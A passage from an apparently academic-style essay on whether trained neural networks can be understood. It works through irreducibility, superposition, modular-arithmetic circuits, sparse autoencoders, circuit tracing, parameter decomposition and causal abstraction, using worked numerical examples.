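
Even if a network is irreducible, people may not need a shortcut. Engineers can find a network's output by running it. They lack an account of how the network produces that output, and irreducibility does not rule one out. Rule 110, for example, is an irreducible cellular automaton that updates each cell in a row according to that cell and its two neighbours. A person can learn the rule in a minute and use it to work out the effect of changing any cell, although the calculation may take a long time.

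But she would not fully meet de Regt's standard for understanding, because she could not say roughly what will happen without calculating it exactly. Whether anyone can do so depends on whether the process has a simpler description at a larger scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such descriptions in the 256 simplest cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256.

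Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as on only if all three cells were on. A block is then on only if it and both its neighbours were on three steps earlier. A run of ten "on" blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps and disappears after 15 steps, and anyone can predict this without following the individual cells.

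Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the only predictable large-scale description they found for it was trivial. It captures only the fact that one pattern of five cells can occur at the start but never afterwards. So an irreducible process can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones people care about. Wolfram agrees. He calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and compares them to the gas laws, but he doubts that the ones in a neural network will reveal how it processes information.

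Lillicrap and Kording advise studying training instead, but this may face a similar obstacle. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a complex system in which feedback makes theorizing difficult and small initial differences can have large effects. On this account, training is hard to understand because of its structure, not because researchers lack access or ability.

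### Measuring insight by the length of a proof

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove things about it with less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to measure understanding. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

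Examining the models' weights revealed a simple method. Transformers contain attention heads, components that set how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that each prove a minimum accuracy for a model. A program that uses no knowledge of the mechanism has to try all 16.8 million inputs. The others use some knowledge of the mechanism to skip cases, and use the worst case for whatever that knowledge does not explain.

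| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the model divides into paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. In the shortest type of proof, knowing which quantities barely vary raised the proved accuracy from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation. Proofs based on more faithful descriptions of the attention head also tended to guarantee higher accuracy.

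The missing accuracy comes largely from small errors that have no known pattern. Suppose a calculation adds 100 independent errors, each of plus or minus 1. The total is usually between −20 and 20, but a proof that assumes the worst must allow for any total between −100 and 100. Gross and colleagues had to allow for such large errors in some of their proofs that the proofs guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

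A person can understand the models' method from two sentences, yet even the 95.3% guarantee takes 34 million operations. So people might still understand a network that has no short proofs, though they would be limited in what they could guarantee about it. The models were also tiny, with one layer and one attention head, and the proofs led to no new kind of insight. Nobody knows how well the proof method would work on a large language model.

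### Explanations found by machines

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes interpretability as laborious work for specialists, who have so far explained only toy models or small fragments of larger ones. Other AI systems could do much of this work, and they could try far more ideas than people can. The theorems would still apply, because if P ≠ NP, no machine can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. But these systems would need to succeed only on the networks that people use.

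Software can also do some of the checking. Hadad and colleagues wrote programs that remove parts of a network one at a time and use a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to check whether the remaining circuit still matches the whole. The verifier joins a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The proof can cover every image within a small distance of a chosen one, which sampling cannot do. In tests on standard vision models, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by sampling stop matching the full network.

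Such a proof covers only the chosen region of inputs, and it does not explain what the circuit's parts do. If the circuit has a dozen parts, an engineer could study them, learn their roles and predict the effects of interventions. She would then understand the behaviour even though software found the circuit and proved it faithful, just as students understand proofs they learned from a textbook. If the circuit has 50,000 parts, she may know that it is faithful and still have no idea how it works. She would be like someone who trusts Burge's mathematical genius.

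The difficult case is an explanation that people can read but only partly check. Suppose software labels 1,000 components of a model, and engineers test 50 labels chosen at random and find them all correct. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the labels are wrong, but that could still be nearly 60 labels. Some of these could belong to components that matter only in rare and dangerous situations, and testing more labels at random would find them slowly.

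By Khalifa's standard, the engineers do not fully understand the model because they do not yet know that the whole explanation is correct. By Wilkenfeld's, they understand it better than before if the short account lets them work out more accurate information about it. They can test this by using the explanation to predict what new interventions will do and then carrying them out, without checking every label. Correct predictions would show that they understand the parts of the model involved, but they would be relying on the software for the rest.

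## How a change of representation can make a network understandable

People can fail to explain a system because they describe it in the wrong terms. When they study a brain or a trained network, they can't easily tell whether this has happened, because they don't know what the correct explanation looks like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, which people already understood.

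### A chip studied like a brain

The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. It contains 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Its design is symbolic, and computer science undergraduates learn how such designs work. To add the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers), the chip reads the instruction, sends the numbers to a circuit that adds them, and stores the result. That circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

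Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip that was accurate enough to run three video games. They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Some transistors mattered for only one game, but they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that are not specific to any game. A careless researcher might have concluded from the removals that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

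Other methods also found patterns that meant little. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct part in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. The most successful method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But someone who knew all this would still not know how the chip processes information.

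People designed the chip and teach students how it works, so these failures do not show that it is beyond human understanding. Similarly, researchers who examine a network unit by unit and find nonsense have learned that this method fails, but they need a further argument to conclude that every method fails.

The study is weaker evidence that a good description of a trained network exists. Jonas and Kording knew that the chip had one because engineers had worked it out before building the chip, and nobody did this for a trained network. Their tests were also limited, because they ran only the start-up of each game, which used many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also suggest that someone with a strong understanding of binary numbers might have been able to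 look for an adder. Such a person would already know how the chip represents numbers, but researchers usually lack that kind of knowledge about a network.

### Directions instead of units

Suppose a network uses two units, often called neurons, to represent whether a text is in French and whether it is about cooking. When the text is in French, the network adds 0.6 to the first unit's activation and 0.8 to the second's. When the text is about cooking, it adds −0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The pairs (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are directions on a graph with one axis for each unit.

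| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Projection on A | Projection on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking only | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| French and cooking | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

For a French recipe, the units read −0.2 and 1.4. Neither number can be interpreted by itself. For example, the second unit would also read 1.4 for a text that was 1.75 times as French as usual and had nothing to do with cooking. To recover the properties, a researcher projects the activations on each direction, which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. For A, this gives 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. For B, it gives −0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1, so both properties are present.

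Knowing the directions also lets the researcher intervene precisely. If she subtracts (−0.8, 0.6) from the activations for the French recipe, she is left with (0.6, 0.8), and the rest of the network will treat the text as French but not about cooking. Changing either unit alone would affect both properties.

### More features than units

The two directions in this example are perpendicular, so neither property affects the projection onto the other's direction. Two units allow only two perpendicular directions. A network can still represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition, but the features then interfere with each other to some degree.

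For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the projections on the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU changes the negative values to 0, so the later layers receive 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network can still detect both, though more weakly. If all three are present, they cancel out and both units are 0, just as when no features are present. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

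Most properties of text are rare in this way. Few sentences, for example, are about both balloons and tax law. In a larger layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3%, so the layer could hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2022 that small networks do learn superposition when features are rare. Whole computations can also share units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a toy network that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 units, with only one circuit active at a time.

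Superposition would explain why most single units in language models don't match any recognisable concept, since each unit would contribute to many features. It also makes the features harder to find. Activations of (0.5, 0.87) could mean that the first two of the three features are present, or that a fourth feature lies in exactly that direction. Researchers can't tell which from one example, so they have to look for directions that explain many examples, using only a few features for each example.

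### A network that adds like a clock

The best-known success of this approach concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with 0 following 112. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs, which it quickly memorised while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right.

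Nanda and colleagues found its method with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The weights that turn each input number into activations looked complicated in their original form. Rewritten as waves, they had substantial strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used just five. A position on a wave is an angle, and this suggested an algorithm that is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock:

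1. **Numbers become angles.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle.
2. **The angles add.** The sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees. The network gets the cosine and sine of the sum from those of the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
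3. **The network reads off the answer.** It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 90 degrees. The answer 3 is at 90 degrees exactly, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.

On this clock, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, one for each frequency. Suppose the clock has a second dial on which each hour moves the hand 150 degrees. The answer 4 is 30 degrees from the right answer on the first dial but 150 degrees from it on the second, so its scores of 0.87 and −0.87 cancel. Across both dials, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

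To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing everything else from its output instead lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been mostly noise. A formula with one wave for each of the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

A person can learn this account in a few minutes and use it to predict what happens if someone removes a dial or turns one of the hands. The raw weights contain the same information but are almost useless for making such predictions. Much of the difficulty in understanding this network came from the form in which people first saw it.

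### Three years of argument about the clock

The network was among the simplest that researchers have studied in detail, yet they soon disagreed about how general its algorithm was. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained very similar networks to do addition that wraps around at 59. Some had ordinary attention heads, and others gave every input the same fixed attention. The networks with fixed attention also placed numbers on circles, but then seemed to add them by a different method.

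Zhong and colleagues called it the pizza algorithm because it uses points inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The midpoint of the first pair is in the direction of 225 degrees, and the midpoint of the second is in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on the line joining these two directions, while pairs that add up to 4 have theirs on the line from 60 to 240 degrees. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

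This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles, so numbers that are opposite on one are close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three circles. They also found networks that used more complicated methods, and others that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

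If small changes in design can lead to different algorithms, researchers may have to start again with each new network. Two later papers dispute this conclusion. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks both follow one general strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each dial in the networks narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits all the dials well.

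They also found that the number of dials grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap around. Making that number ten times larger makes the table of sums a hundred times larger but adds only a few dials. A good representation can therefore keep an explanation short even when the task becomes much larger.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found the disc-shaped pattern of the pizza algorithm in its middle layer. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This is awkward for the field, since the clock is its standard example of a fully understood network. The argument is partly about how much two procedures can differ and still be called the same algorithm, and partly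 about what the middle layer computes, which nobody had fully explained.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier accounts described the middle layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its units turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues explain that in pizza networks, each unit computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. These areas add up to roughly the area under the whole curve, which gives the cosine the network needs. This explanation let them put an upper limit on the layer's error across all inputs without trying each one.

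All these revised explanations still include the circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in a network that does the sums with images. Researchers thus found the right terms for describing these networks early, but took years to work out what the networks do in those terms, and still do not fully agree.

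### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Networks that learn modular multiplication are an even clearer example of networks that look complicated only because of how people describe them. Earlier researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to these networks and found that they seemed to use every frequency. The researchers concluded that multiplication needs a less tidy method than addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the networks looked this way because the researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

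The idea is the same as that of a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms. If numbers wrap around at 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, someone can look them up in the table as 3² and 3³, then add the exponents to get 3⁵, which the table gives as 5. This matches the direct calculation, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Ordering the numbers by their exponents, as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, turns multiplication into addition.

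Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply numbers that wrap around at 113 and reordered the numbers in this way. None of the 512 units in its middle layer closely followed a single wave in the ordinary order, but 496 did in the new order, and the input weights then had strong waves at just four frequencies. The network itself did not change. Nguyen found the pattern in networks for ten different prime numbers, and in about 80% of networks that started training from different random weights.

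Nguyen presented this work alone at a workshop, and the evidence is patterns in the weights and activations, without interventions like those of Nanda and colleagues. The new order also came from centuries-old mathematics. Anyone who knows that powers turn multiplication into addition can guess what to look for, but nobody has a comparable theory of everything a language model does.

### Sparse autoencoders

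Researchers therefore use software to search language models for useful directions. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that turns the activations from one place in a model into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original activations from that list, and is trained to do this accurately with as few non-zero entries as possible. Each entry corresponds to a direction, and researchers try to work out what it represents by reading the texts that make it large. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

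Researchers can measure how much such a list leaves out by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and seeing how much worse it gets. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text only about as well as GPT-4 had 10% of the way through its training. Comparing against training progress makes losses look large, because models improve fastest early in training, but this loss came from replacing just one of GPT-4's many layers.

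The features also depend on researchers' choices. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features found depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Some representations may not be single directions. Researchers have found that certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, much as the small networks arrange numbers. An autoencoder might describe the circle as several separate features and hide the relation between them.

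In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on a practical task. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that the training examples didn't cover. They compared detectors built from the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to find the one direction that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe worked almost perfectly, while the autoencoder-based detectors did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

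This result counts against the autoencoders more than against the representation view. The probe succeeded because the model did represent harmfulness along a direction, or something close to one, which the autoencoder had failed to capture well. But a probe can find only properties that people already have labelled examples of, so it can't find features that nobody had thought to look for, as researchers wanted autoencoders to do. It also doesn't explain how the model computes or uses the property.

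### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a model gets from its input to its output. Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind its account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, is meant to show those steps. Researchers train a simpler replacement for parts of the model, in which features in earlier layers contribute to features in later ones. For a given prompt, software then draws a graph showing which features affected other features and the output.

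In one example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a step from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the "Texas" features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step rather than simply memorising a link between Dallas and Austin.

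Anthropic reported in 2025 that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published examples are mostly successes. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases. To trace a prompt, the researchers add corrections for the replacement's errors. The graph then matches the model's output, but part of that output may come from corrections that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word.

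Anthropic's researchers concluded that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms seemed to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This fits the view that complex models are beyond human understanding, but the features the researchers used may also still have been the wrong terms for the description. Nguyen's multiplication network also seemed to need every frequency when the numbers were in their ordinary order.

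Bushnaq and colleagues object that the replacement is a different kind of function from the original network. Someone who understands the replacement may still not know which of the network's weights produce a behaviour, so they may not be able to change that behaviour by editing the weights or predict what the network will do with unfamiliar types of text.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Between two layers, a network's weights form a matrix, a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. The four weights below would read properties A and B from the two units in the earlier example and pass each one to its own output. They are the sum of two simpler tables:

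| | Whole table | Piece for A | Piece for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Output 2 | −0.8, 0.6 | 0, 0 | −0.8, 0.6 |

For a text that is French but not about cooking, the units have the values (0.6, 0.8). The piece for B then contributes −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so deleting it would change nothing. In a real network, the pieces usually overlap, and nobody can see their boundaries. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with each input needing as few of them as possible. It also tries to ensure that weakening the other pieces, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. It does this by finding the most damaging combination it can and adjusting the pieces to reduce the damage.

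In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that they had applied the method to a whole language model, except for the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The search produced about 10,000 pieces that the model used, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. Some had clear functions, such as helping to recognise "it" followed by a verb like "is". Others worked across several attention heads at once, which may explain why individual heads are often hard to interpret. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts words about emotions.

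They used several measures of how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model performed as well as the pieces do.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3.02 | 8% |

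When the loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls from about 6.7% to 4.9%. So the most important pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss the finer skill it acquired during most of its training.

The results were worse in a harsher test, in which software searched for ways of weakening the supposedly unneeded pieces that would change the output as much as possible. The difference between the two models' outputs, on a measure that is zero when they are identical, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their pieces are "clearly not at all robust" to this. They doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, but pieces that the method classifies as irrelevant can still have large effects in combination.

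Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, the type of replacement that circuit tracing uses. With the same number of active parts, their method reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods towards the same goal, but their method still performed better on tests it had not been trained for.

### From small networks to large ones

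The networks that learned modular arithmetic show that a network can have an intelligible method even when its units, examined one at a time, seem to make no sense. Earlier researchers could not make sense of the multiplication network's units, but almost all the units became understandable once Nguyen put the numbers in another order. Anyone who cites unintelligible single units as evidence for the limit view therefore has to explain why a large language model is different.

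Modular addition might be an unusually easy case. It has a short exact rule, which researchers knew before they looked inside the network. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. A language model has to deal with grammar, chemistry, jokes and the plots of novels, and for most of these nobody can write down a rule that would suggest where to look. The modular addition result is therefore poor evidence that there are compact rules for what language models do.

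Success on parts of large models is better evidence, because researchers did not choose those models for their simplicity. Claude's two paths for addition, the step through Texas and the circle of weekdays all show that some of what a large model does has a short description in familiar terms. But researchers chose which behaviours to publish, and Anthropic reported that its method had worked on only about a quarter of prompts. Researchers probably explain the easiest behaviours first, so what the model does on the other three quarters may not have such a short description.

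A model could also have too many pieces for one person to study, even if each piece had a clear meaning. Someone who spent a minute on each of the 10,000 pieces in the small language model would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would have about 150 million pieces, and studying them at the same rate would take more than 1,200 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the number would grow that fast. In the addition networks, the number of dials grew very slowly as the task got larger, but a larger language model also learns more facts and skills, which may need their own pieces.

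Nobody yet knows whether the unexplained share of large models' behaviour is shrinking, as the representation view predicts. Researchers tested the autoencoder on one layer of GPT-4, circuit tracing on selected prompts to Claude, and parameter decomposition on a whole model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. They also used different measures of success, and even the two figures for equivalent training are hard to compare across models of such different sizes. Better evidence would come from applying successive methods to the same large model, using the same measure each time and prompts the researchers had not picked.

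## When a symbolic causal account is true of a network

Researchers who describe a network in better terms still have to show that the description is true of it. The usual test comes from a theory called causal abstraction, and it requires the network and the algorithm proposed to describe it to give the same outputs and respond in the same way to interventions. But a proof published in 2025 shows that, without further restrictions, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can pass this test.

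### When one causal model summarises another

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when a causal model with few variables is a true summary of one with many. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and a campaign can try to influence them with two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The voters form three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a simpler model can replace the 99 votes with three totals, one for each group. The simpler model is a true summary if running an advertisement in it always gives the same totals as running that advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up the votes.

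A loose version of this idea allows false summaries. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, while in a second model neither affects the other. In the first model, an experimenter can set only the switch. In the second, she can only set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off. If she pairs the "on" interventions and the "off" interventions, each pair produces the same result in both models. Each model then counts as a summary of the other, although the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

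The problem is that she was free to choose which interventions correspond, so Beckers and Halpern require the match between interventions to follow from how the states of the two models correspond. In the version they expect to be most useful, constructive abstraction, each variable in the simpler model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed one. The groups don't overlap, and the simpler model can ignore some of the detail. When researchers apply this to a network, the detailed model has a variable for every activation, and the simpler model is the algorithm they think the network follows.

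### Swapping activations between runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents an experimental method based on the theory. Researchers propose an algorithm, look for activations that might correspond to each of its variables, and test the match by intervening on those activations. In the paper's example, a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm adds a and b to get S, then adds c to S.

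The test is called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations that she thinks hold S. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but replaces those activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, S is now 9 while c is still 3, so the network should output 12.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. The table covers this swap and another that takes the activations from (4, 7, 9). For each, it shows what the network would output if the swapped activations held something else.

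| What the activations hold | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Unlike the swap from (4, 5, 6), the swap from (4, 7, 9) can show whether the network adds a and b first or some other pair. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs to test. Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires.

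Interchange interventions can show whether information carried by a network's activations affects its output, whereas a probe shows only whether the information is present. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe detects information that has no effect on the output. Swapping the activations that carry it would not change the output, so the network would fail an interchange intervention test.

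Geiger and colleagues applied their method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A symbolic algorithm solves this task by comparing words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT, an early transformer, classified about 88% of new examples correctly, while an older type of network classified 46% correctly. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the structure of the algorithm and that the older network did not. Geiger and colleagues cite Lillicrap and Kording for the opinion that such explanations are a hopeless goal for complex networks, and offer BERT as a counterexample.

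The match with BERT was only partial. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to such cases by measuring how far a simpler model is from being an exact summary. Their measure does not determine how large an error is acceptable, which depends on what people want the explanation for.

### Translating before swapping

Swapping whole units works only if each variable in the algorithm has its own units. The altered counting network doesn't meet this condition. Instead of the count h1 and the "both on" signal h2, it stores the mixtures m = h1 + h2 and n = h1 + 2 × h2, and it outputs 4m − 3n, which equals h1 − 2 × h2.

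Suppose a researcher copies the "both on" signal from a run with both inputs on into a run with one input on. The count and the signal are then each 1, so the output should be 1 − 2 = −1. Swapping m alone gives 9, and swapping n alone gives −8. To get the right result, she has to translate the mixtures back into h1 and h2, replace h2 with 1, and convert the result into mixtures again. This gives m = 2 and n = 3, so the output is 8 − 9 = −1.

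A reversible translation of this kind is called an alignment map. Nobody knows the right map for a large network in advance, so researchers use software to learn one. Their usual method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm requires.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success of this method. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers could not align this algorithm with groups of units in a trained network, but they succeeded after rotating the activations. A rotation is a simple linear map that expresses the same activations along different directions.

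### A match for every algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any network can match any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
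- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

The theorem does not imply that a network that adds is multiplying, because its last assumption is that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. But if they do, and the other assumptions hold, some map will make them agree under interchange interventions too. With unrestricted maps, interventions therefore provide no information beyond what the outputs already provide.

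This can happen with a network that never adds anything. Suppose the network looks up each total in a stored table covering all 1,000 possible inputs. A map could rewrite its activations for (1, 2, 3) as a + b = 3, a = 1 and c = 3. If a researcher changes the value of a + b to 9 and translates back, she gets the activations for (1, 8, 3), because b must now be 8. The network looks up that input and outputs 12, just as a network that added a and b would.

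This map doesn't always work. If the swap made a + b equal to 18 while a was still 1, b would have to be 17, which is not a digit. A more complicated map could send such cases to another entry with the right total, and the theorem guarantees that such a map exists if the network meets the assumptions. In general, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does, and select activations that give the required output.

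Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last assumption.

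The maps had to be complicated to achieve this. One of the models, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map made of an eight-layer neural network matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Linear maps matched it almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

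This is good evidence that training changed something real, since the same algorithm needed a much simpler translation afterwards. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to conclude that the trained model represents the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network represents in some other way. Some small networks, for example, store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude. If researchers allow every map, almost any algorithm will count as a match for the network. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map to accept in return for a better match.

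### Several accounts of one network

Even very simple maps can match one network to more than one algorithm. The usual account of the counting network uses the variables "count" and "both". But h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is on, so the network also fits an account with the variables "either" and "both".

| Inputs on | Count (h1) | Both (h2) | Either (h1 − h2) | Count − 2 × both | Either − both |
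|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

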